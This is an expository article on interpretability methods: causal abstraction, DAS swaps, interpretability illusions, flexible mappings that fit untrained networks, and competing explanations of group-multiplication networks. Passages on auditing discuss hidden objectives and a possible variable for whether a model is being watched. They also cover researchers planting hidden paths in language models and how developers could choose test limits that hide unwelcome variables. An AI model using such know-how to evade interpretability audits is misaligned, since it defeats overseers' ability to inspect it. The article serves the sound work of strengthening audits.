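The output depends on the input only through unit $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2\cdot 2+1=5$, the same as if the input itself had been replaced. The direction combines $h_1$'s information about the input with $h_2$'s effect on the output, which the network never does on ordinary inputs.

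They found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. They first used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names inside a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Swapping the value along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, and swapping the entire block increased the preference by 8%. They then repeated the test in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. There the swap reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components ignore.

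Wu and colleagues, who include all five of the Alpaca researchers, replied that the check for illusions would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, they removed from $h_3$ the part that doesn't affect the output, and the swap from 5 into 1 then gave 1.8. They got 1.8 because they didn't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' swapping method requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. But the suspect direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions, so the toy example illustrates the concern but doesn't settle it.

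On GPT-2, the two sides got nearly the same numbers but interpreted them differently. The suspect direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues read 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and compare it with IIAs of around 85% for Alpaca. They point out that a model can lose half of its preference without changing its answer, for instance when its probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component that shifts the preference by almost half is important, because circuits spread a signal over several components.

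Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, place one landmark in another's city, and had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this tests a hypothesis with almost no content, "return the source's answer", which many directions will satisfy. This criticism of the choice of hypothesis is strong, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates.

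In Alpaca, the published code swaps the residual stream, which is the state that one layer passes to the next. Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely there, but a swap can still produce a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a disc. If all natural states lie within a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

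Grant and colleagues measured such departures for several common methods, including Boundless DAS. They stress that many are harmless because later layers ignore them. In the Alpaca study's setting, they added a training penalty for unnatural states, and the swapped states moved closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy. This is reassuring about the price result, since a mapping that depended heavily on unnatural states should have become less accurate.

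*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often the problem occurs. Liu and Chen planted hidden paths in four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B. The paths were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which swaps had relied on them. They then trained DAS on these models to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. For the kinds of path that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted paths. Gradient descent selects for whatever changes the answer, so DAS learns to use a shortcut if the network contains one.

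Ordinary networks seem to contain few such paths. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their natural range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. Their detector can also miss a path in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so the 0.8% figure covers only the paths it can detect.

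An auditor usually can't rely on a swap that works through a path the model doesn't normally use, because the finding is supposed to describe what the model does without intervention.

### Letting the data suggest the hypothesis

The Alpaca researchers could score their four hypotheses, but they couldn't tell from a score of 0.70 what to try next. Work from 2026 has begun to help with this. AI agents now also form hypotheses during audits, but the methods here work directly on swaps and internal measurements.

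Li and colleagues start with a hypothesis that works on some inputs and try to find which ones. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

In the logic puzzle, the inputs fell into two groups at the site where the final answer had an IIA of 0.78. Swaps worked within each group but failed between them. Since $o_1\wedge o_2$ was always false in one group and always true in the other, it was the variable to add. Splitting the inputs again, at a site where the new variable worked only partly, revealed $o_1$.

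The same method can show that a variable stores less than its name implies. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the part of the state that stores the language spoken in a city, but the mapping they trained had an IIA of only 14.3%. After they split the inputs, swaps succeeded about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, and rarely elsewhere. The mapping had separated a couple of large groups of cities, though the researchers had named the variable "language".

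People still choose the task, the starting hypothesis and the 98% threshold, and they have to describe the groups. In the list-of-names experiment, inputs that fit the researchers' description, "the ends of the list", had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's internal state picked out inputs with an IIA of 98%, so the description had missed something.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* works without a starting hypothesis. Its method assumes a small number of hidden factors account for how neurons influence one another, and that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and one that responds only to it. Under those assumptions, the pattern of influences determines which neurons belong to which factor. The researchers tried the method on five small networks they had trained to recognise multiples of 6 among numbers up to a million. A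 person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3, then combine the results.

The learned factors matched these expected concepts with an average score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect, against 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. One factor followed divisibility by 2 closely, with a correlation of 0.80. The match for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The researchers can't tell whether the method missed that step or the networks use some other trick that works for numbers up to a million. Somebody would have to think of the trick and compare it with the factors to recognise it, so people still have to supply hypotheses at the end, as a list of concepts to look for. The researchers also set the number of factors to three, and their theory assumes this number is known.

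Sometimes the data suggest a hypothesis that contradicts the obvious one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The obvious hypothesis was that the model does arithmetic on a circle of twelve, since language models are known to represent months in a circle and small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic use circles. The researchers first used DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. IIA was close to 100% for both months and above 95% for the number to add. These results didn't help to choose between algorithms, because any method of solving the problem needs those three quantities.

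Two observations raised doubts about the circle. The results looked much the same for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, and no circle was visible at the point in layer 18 where the model combined its inputs. The researchers therefore tried moving the relevant part of the state between tasks. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they moved it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with an extra hundred. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, yet they produced different numbers, which would be impossible if the model used only a circle of twelve positions. Llama adds in ordinary base 10 and then converts the total to a month.

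The swaps also explained some of the model's mistakes. On the month questions Llama got wrong, the correct sum was present in 63% of the swaps, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

The deciding experiment depended on someone thinking to test plain addition alongside the calendar questions. Near-perfect scores on months alone would also have been compatible with the circle. The researchers also chose which quantities to look for and how strongly a neuron had to contribute before they counted it. They asked only about moving forward in time, so they left open whether the model uses the same addition for "four months before July". They also left open how it turns 14 into February.

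## Untrained networks that pass the test

The Alpaca researchers allowed only rotations when they matched a hypothesis to the model's internal state, and only two of their four hypotheses scored well. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without it, and under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for any network that solves the same task. They also trained flexible mappings that matched an algorithm to untrained language models with random weights.

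### The theorem

DAS rotates a layer's state into a new list of numbers of the same length and assigns some of those numbers to each variable. After each swap, it reverses the rotation. This works because rotations are invertible, meaning they can be undone exactly. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function, including ones that bend the space of states in complicated ways.

They make five assumptions:

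1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. Sentences and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
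5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Given these, some mapping exists under which every swap has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose a task has four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and the network has a hidden layer of two numbers. The analyst re-describes the layer's state on input $k$ as $(k,k)$. Each new number identifies the input, so either one determines the value of any variable in any hypothesis. The analyst assigns the hypothesis's variable to the first number. Copying that number from source input $s$ into base input $b$ gives $(s,b)$.

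If $s$ and $b$ differ, no input ever produces this description, so the analyst can choose which state it stands for. The analyst looks up the answer the hypothesis predicts for the swap and picks a state that makes the rest of the network give that answer. The analyst fills in 12 mixed pairs this way. The network already answers the other four pairs correctly. To fit a different hypothesis to the same network, the analyst only has to change some of the 12 entries.

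The full proof applies this idea layer by layer to an infinite list of inputs. A single real number has enough possible values to label every input on the list, and the swaps can never use up all the states that lead to a given answer. Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting, since the mapping amounts to a table of the desired answers.

The second assumption matters most for what a test can still reject. In the XOR network with two hidden neurons, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden state, so no mapping could make the network match a formula that had to tell them apart. When a network discards information like this, a test can reject a hypothesis however flexible the mapping is. But transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, seem to discard very little in this strict sense. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random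 weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision.

### The same/different task again

That a mapping exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original DAS experiments on the same/different task with three kinds of mapping. Each object was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The simplest mapping assigned whole neurons to variables. The linear mapping worked as in DAS. The non-linear mapping was a reversible network, which splits a state into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and adds to each half a learned function of the other:

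$$y_1=x_1+F(x_2),\qquad y_2=x_2+G(y_1).$$

$F$ and $G$ can be as complicated as the analyst likes, because subtracting them in reverse order always recovers the original state. In the main experiments this mapping had ten layers, more than the network it was supposed to explain.

The researchers tested the same three hypotheses as Geiger, Wu and colleagues: both relations, the first relation only, and the first object's identity. They trained each mapping on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

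The evidence that the network works out the relations early and then combines them depended on using linear mappings. With those mappings, the two hypotheses about relations did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original study. With non-linear mappings, both hypotheses had nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

The researchers then tested the hypothesis with both relations on a network with random weights. The most flexible mapping reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. As they trained the network, simpler mappings gradually reached high scores too.

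A network that can't do the task can pass this test because every example includes a swap, so each state goes through the mapping before it reaches the later layers. The mapping can compute the right answer and then produce a state that makes the random layers output it. Measuring the network's accuracy without swaps would show that it can't do the task. But a trained network that does the task by some other algorithm would pass that check.

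### The hypothesis that still failed

Accuracy for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity stayed near chance (50%) with all three kinds of mapping. The non-linear mapping seems to have been too small to memorise the full set of swaps. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them. When they trained it on all 1.28 million, its accuracy never rose above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on.

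To find out why, they checked whether the network gave any two different inputs the same hidden state, which would have broken their second assumption. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no such pair.

The trained network did make the job harder, though. In its first hidden layer, the closest states for inputs with the same two relations were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest states for inputs whose relations differed were about 0.011 apart, 19 times as far. This ratio was only about two for the raw inputs and rose to about 45 by the third layer. The network was giving nearly identical states to inputs it could treat alike, so a mapping that needs the first object's identity has to separate states that are almost the same.

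This failure is probably informative about the network, in which relations are easy to read but objects are hard to read. But it also depends on the size of the mapping, and a larger mapping might have succeeded.

### Language models with random weights

For a more realistic test, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient of a gift, as in the GPT-2 studies. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

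Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But the non-linear mapping fitted the hypothesis to models of every size, and fitted it perfectly when their weights were random. The trained versions of the two smallest models scored lower than the untrained ones. The researchers suspect that long training had concentrated these models' states in a few directions, which made the information in them harder to extract.

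They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000.

| Mapping | IIA as the 410-million-parameter model trained |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rose roughly with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Became perfect as training went on |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | High from early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
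| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

An analyst with the eight-layer mapping would have found the algorithm thousands of steps before the model could use it.

The theorem doesn't predict these results for untrained models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. It doesn't strictly cover the same/different experiments either, since their inputs vary continuously and can't be listed. It guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on inputs left out of the table. The experiments produced mappings that worked on new examples, for networks outside the theorem's scope. But they covered only one hypothesis on language models and three on the small network, and one of those three failed. Together, the theorem and experiments show that a high IIA can come from the mapping alone, but not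 that an analyst can find any algorithm in any network in practice.

### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had argued about a similar problem for decades. On an early account of computation, a physical system runs a program if someone can pair its states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition is far too easy to meet. A rock warming in the sun passes through slightly different states. If a program goes through states A, B, A, B, an analyst can label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth B, and on this account the rock has run the program. If almost any object implements almost any computation in this sense, we learn nothing about a brain by saying that it computes something.

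David Chalmers answered in 1996 that implementation requires more than a sequence of labels. The program's state has to divide into components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. This must also hold for states that never occur, and labelling the rock's history doesn't establish what the rock would have done if one part had been different.

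Causal abstraction includes demands of this kind, because every swap tests what happens when a variable takes a different value. Geiger and colleagues, who described the hand-built same/different network, therefore regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Chalmers asked for separate parts, but an unrestricted mapping lets the analyst invent them. In the four-input example, the two new numbers are separate only in the analyst's description, and each depends on the layer's whole state.

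Unlike the older argument, the theorem applies only to a system that already gives the right outputs and has room for the algorithm, so it doesn't apply to rocks. But auditors often examine networks that already give the right answers on tests.

### Whether a perfect match explains anything

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still count these matches as implementation. From a perfect match, the analyst learns what the network would do if any variable had a different value, and can change one variable while leaving the others alone. Many philosophers think a causal explanation consists of exactly this kind of information. The proof can also be used to control a network through an algorithm the analyst chooses. But Geiger and colleagues argue that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

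Their example is the second circuit for the same/different task, which they call $M^*$. It computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and then goes straight to the answer, $D_2$. The usual hypothesis fits if the analyst equates $B_1$ with $D_1$ and counts $B_2$ as 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Here is the swap of $B_2$ with the same base and source as in the hand-built network:

| Run | $D_1$ | $D_2$ (the answer) | $B_2$ by the analyst's rule |
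|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (0,1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with $B_2$ from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hypothesis predicts that the answer changes to 1, and it does. But $D_2$ was 0 in both runs, so copying it from the source would have changed nothing. The analyst had to keep $D_1$ at 1 and set $D_2$ to match it. In general, setting $B_2$ to 1 in this circuit means making $D_2$ equal to $D_1$, and setting $B_2$ to 0 means making $D_2$ the opposite. All 256 swaps give the predicted answer, but only because the analyst's rule supplies the second pair's relation.

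Geiger and colleagues propose judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. A perfect match would leave little more to ask for if researchers cared only about one network on a fixed list of inputs, but they almost never do. They see a small sample of behaviour, the task usually has vague boundaries, and they often want to know what the system will do after further training.

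Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs show the same relation when the pairs contain shapes and faces. If the child really compares relations, the same algorithm should work with arrows pointing up and down, once the child recognises the arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the internal variable stood for "same expression" at most, not sameness in general. Similarly, a mapping that follows a network's own way of storing information should carry over to new inputs, because the network will store them in the same way as the old ones, but there is no reason to expect this of a contrived mapping.

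The strength of this reply is that it sets a test contrived mappings can fail, and one did. When Sutter and colleagues trained their mapping for the gift task on one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA was low. The mapping had handled new sentences well only when the names were familiar.

Geiger and colleagues make a weaker point when they call the mappings strikingly difficult to find, even with reversible networks. That was true of the hypothesis about the first object's identity, but the researchers learned nearly perfect mappings for several other hypotheses, so the reply has to rest on prediction.

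### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

There is some evidence that variables found with linear mappings do predict behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied five tasks, including the gift task, the Alpaca price task and multiple-choice exam questions. For each task, they took a hypothesis that earlier researchers had proposed and tested, and located its variables on ordinary inputs. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect how the task is solved, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or using names from another language. These changes made the models less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

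Their best method runs the model on the new prompt, takes the part of its state that represents the hypothesis's variable, and copies it into runs on several familiar prompts. If the model then tends to give the same answer as it gave on the new prompt, that answer probably came through the variable, and the method predicts that it is right. If the familiar prompts' other details often change the result, the method predicts a mistake.

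Huang and colleagues scored their predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary inputs, the methods that used the hypothesis's variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On the altered inputs, they did significantly better than the existing methods, which used either confidence or parts of the model's internal state chosen without regard to their causal role. The swap method improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84%.

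This is good evidence that a match can be informative about new inputs. It doesn't settle how to choose between hypotheses, because Huang and colleagues used one established hypothesis per task, and a rival might have predicted mistakes equally well. They also didn't compare linear mappings with very flexible ones. Finally, they needed tasks with known right answers, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not have.

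### Ways to limit the mapping

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, and $M^*$ shows why this helps. Suppose the answer is 1 when $D_2$ is above 0.5, and take a base where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0. The hypothesis predicts that swapping in $B_2$ from a source where $(D_1,D_2)$ is (0,1) or (1,0) will change the answer to 1, so each swap must raise $D_2$ by more than 0.5. The effects of linear swaps add up, so a source at (1,1) must raise $D_2$ by more than 1, which also changes the answer to 1. But the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays at 0 for this source. No linear mapping onto $D_1$ and $D_2$ can satisfy all three predictions, so an auditor who allowed only linear mappings would correctly reject the hypothesis.

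The drawback of linear mappings is that some networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a vector gives a symbol's identity and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. They knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was stored non-linearly, but researchers who look mainly with linear tools might not find one. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear mappings for the gift task because the linear score followed the model's accuracy, but they couldn't justify this preference formally. The linear mapping's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the mapping may have learned part of the task itself.

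Allowing only linear mappings therefore makes a good match more convincing but a failed search less so. If an auditor using only linear mappings finds no variable for whether someone is watching, the model may still have one that a linear mapping can't find.

Another safeguard is to run the same search on untrained networks. If 20 randomised copies of a model all reach 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did under the non-linear mapping, then the $p$-value from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is 1, and the trained model's 100% is no evidence. This control catches mappings that are too flexible. An analyst could use it to choose the mapping, allowing more flexibility only while untrained copies still fail. But it does little to detect a mapping that exploits something the model learned for another purpose.

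Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what a network represents. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, and favouring probes with short descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, they never agreed on a solution.

Held-out inputs help only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that exposes a bad mapping, and someone has to think of that difference. For the gift task, new names exposed the mapping but random new sentences didn't. Suppose a network copies its first input, and the second input equals the first in every example. The hypothesis that the network copies the second input will pass on any number of new examples until someone tries one where the two inputs differ. This can happen even with a simple linear mapping.

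In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger assume that an analyst already has a correct hypothesis and knows which block of numbers stands for each variable. They find that the only re-descriptions of the state certain to keep every such correspondence intact are those that change each block separately, in any invertible way, and then perhaps reorder the numbers. An invertible change within a block is therefore harmless even if it is nonlinear, but mixing blocks is not guaranteed to preserve the correspondence.

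Their counterexample closely resembles $M^*$. Take two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and replace the first with $x_1\oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. Setting the original $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the second number into the first, rather than setting one number to a fixed value. Reading the original $x_1$ also now requires both numbers.

This suggests a more principled rule than "linear only", because the theorem's construction depends on mixing everything in a layer. But an auditor would have to know the blocks before applying the rule, and Zaghw and colleagues don't show how to find them. Some mixtures also preserve a particular hypothesis, so mixing alone doesn't prove that a mapping is wrong. Their experiment used small networks trained on synthetic data. Four of ten additional networks reconstructed the data accurately enough to keep, and edits designed for a reference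 network had nearly the intended effects in all four.

### Who would set the limit in an audit

In an audit, somebody has to judge how flexible the mapping should be, because IIA scores can't settle it. Every linear mapping is also in the larger class of invertible mappings, so the best achievable score never falls when the analyst allows more mappings. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear mappings where there is reason to believe that the model stores the relevant information linearly.

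The developer may know the model best, but it has a stake in the result. It could choose a permissive limit to make a harmless algorithm easier to fit to the model, or a strict one to make an unwelcome variable harder to find. An outside auditor has less reason to prefer either result, but may know less about how the model stores information. A standards body could set one limit for everyone, but the right limit may depend on the model and the kind of variable.

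In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. They don't say who should choose the hypothesis. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what an interpreter can learn about a model depends on how they can interact with it.

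Their example of a justified claim is that a given intervention changes how often a model refuses requests under the tested conditions. Calling the intervention site "the refusal mechanism" would go beyond the evidence. The equivalent for a mapping would be to report that only one of two hypotheses fits under rotations of a stated size, but that both fit under an eight-layer reversible network, where they fit untrained copies of the model equally well.

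An auditor could make the test more reliable by fixing the permitted mappings before seeing any scores and using the same mappings for every hypothesis, whether or not it favours the developer. The auditor would also need enough access to train mappings through the model's internal layers and to run the same search on copies of the model with random weights. An outsider who saw only the finished scores couldn't tell whether the algorithm was in the model or in the mapping.

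## Three explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Sutter and colleagues got hypotheses to fit networks by making the mapping more flexible. Three teams that studied a small mathematical task in 2023 and 2024 disagreed simply because they had looked for different kinds of structure. They trained the same kind of network and could read every weight and test every possible input, yet each team published a different account of the algorithm. A call for auditing standards has since cited the dispute. The last team also scored explanations with a method that cannot give a false explanation too high a score.

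### Combining permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. The network receives two permutations of five objects, $x$ and $y$, and has to output their product $xy$, the single permutation that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. The 120 permutations form a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can be undone and that always combine to give another operation in the set.

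For example, with three objects, let $y$ move the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Let $x$ swap the objects in places 2 and 3.

| Object starts in | After $y$ | After $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
| Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 2 |
| Place 3 | Place 1 | Place 1 |

The product $xy$ therefore swaps places 1 and 3, while $yx$ swaps places 1 and 2, so the order matters.

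The network has one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons. Leaving aside a constant for each answer, it gives every candidate answer $z$ the score

$$\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big)$$

and picks the highest. Each neuron $i$ has a number $l_i$ for every left permutation, a number $r_i$ for every right one, and an output weight $u_i$ for every answer. An explanation has to say what is special about these numbers.

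### Matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A permutation of three objects can be written as a 3-by-3 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in column $i$ and row $j$ if the permutation moves the object in place $i$ to place $j$. Multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. The sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, called its trace, is the number of objects that stay in place.

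The proposed algorithm turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. If the candidate is right, the inverse undoes the product and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For permutations of three objects, the trace is 3 for the right answer and at most 1 for a wrong one.

Permutation matrices break down into smaller building blocks called irreducible representations. The group of permutations of five objects has seven of them. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two, the sign and the standard representation. The sign is a single number that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation is a set of 4-by-4 matrices.

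The idea came from earlier research on networks that add numbers on a circle. Those networks use sines and cosines, which are the entries of rotation matrices. The researchers credit two colleagues with noticing the connection to permutations during a conversation at a party.

They gave four kinds of evidence:

- The traces for the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores.
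- The same two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights.
- The researchers could recover the matrix for $xy$ from the hidden neurons. Deleting its standard part raised the network's error (its loss) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.
- Replacing the relevant neuron outputs with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups, although the choice of representations varied between training runs. They didn't show in detail how neurons that only add and apply ReLU could multiply 4-by-4 matrices. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, the product matrix accounted for 11.3% of the variation, and 12.1% of the variation fitted none of the expected terms. They suspected that this remainder was a by-product of the multiplication.

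### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of the sign. When they plotted the values of $l_i$ for individual neurons, the 120 permutations fell into a few tight clusters.

The clusters were cosets. The permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the large one, because combining any two of them gives another. Sorting all the permutations by where they send that object gives the cosets of this subgroup. With five objects, there are five cosets of 24 permutations each.

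A neuron can use cosets to test part of the answer, such as whether $xy$ moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. Then $l(x)$ is the value of the place whose object $x$ moves to place 3, and $r(y)$ is minus the value of the place to which $y$ moves the object in place 1. Their sum is zero exactly when these two places are the same, which means that $xy$ moves the object from place 1 to place 3. In the example above, both are place 2.

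If the sum is positive, the object cannot end up in place 3, and the neuron lowers the score of every answer that puts it there. If the sum is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, so other neurons have to supply the lost information. With five objects, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation.

The evidence for this explanation was also strong. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, and compared each neuron with every subgroup. Over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, most of them by a factor of more than a million. When they deleted the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

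They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. For example, a network that counts the cosets that contain both the right answer and a candidate is counting the objects that both send to the same place. The trace counts those same objects, so the output scores match the traces under either algorithm and can't be used on their own to tell the two apart.

Other observations favoured the coset explanation. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation. The matrix explanation does not account for this difference.

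### A structure both teams had missed

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both sets of observations were right but incomplete. Wu and Jaburi's team is not the one that defended DAS.

If the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. The 2-by-2 matrices for these movements form an irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. The movements that send one corner to a given place form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had said. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of points that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. The name comes from the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a representation. For five objects, the usual ρ-set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In networks trained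 on four objects, the researchers found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights.

Their explanation says how the neurons fit together. There is one neuron, or a group acting as one, for every pair of points, and all of them use the same set of values. A three-object version would have nine neurons, one for each starting place and finishing place. Here are their outputs for the $x$ and $y$ in the example, using the values 2, 0 and −2:

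| Object starts in | Tests for place 1 | Tests for place 2 | Tests for place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Place 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron subtracts its output from the score of every answer that makes the move it tests for, and adds half its output to the score of every other answer. The right answer sends 1 to 3, 2 to 2 and 3 to 1. All three of those cells are zero, so its score is half the total of 8, which is 4. The other five permutations score 1 or −2.

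The shared values guarantee this result. For any wrong answer, the three sums before ReLU add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and counts against that answer. If neurons used different values, each could still respond to the right cosets, but the result would no longer be guaranteed. The coset explanation doesn't include the values the neurons use, so it can't be used to show that the network gets the answers right.

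The ρ-set explanation also accounts for why networks in the 2023 study learned one representation for permutations of five objects far more often than another, even though both use 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the common representation has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, compared with 10 points and 100 neurons for the rare one.

Later research has supported parts of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives every neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with the simple kind of matrix that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and are trained on every question, and its conclusions don't involve cosets. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) extends the coset account to networks that combine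 a whole sequence of group elements. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how likely training is to select each representation as an open problem. Which representation training selects may matter because networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Interventions that couldn't tell the algorithms apart

Stander and colleagues had also tested their explanation by altering their networks in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and every result came out as they expected. They found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of a number and drops its sign, lowered the network's loss even further. The matrix explanation doesn't predict this.

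Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again from 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a network can't use a coset algorithm there.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
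| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left weights only | 0% | 0% |
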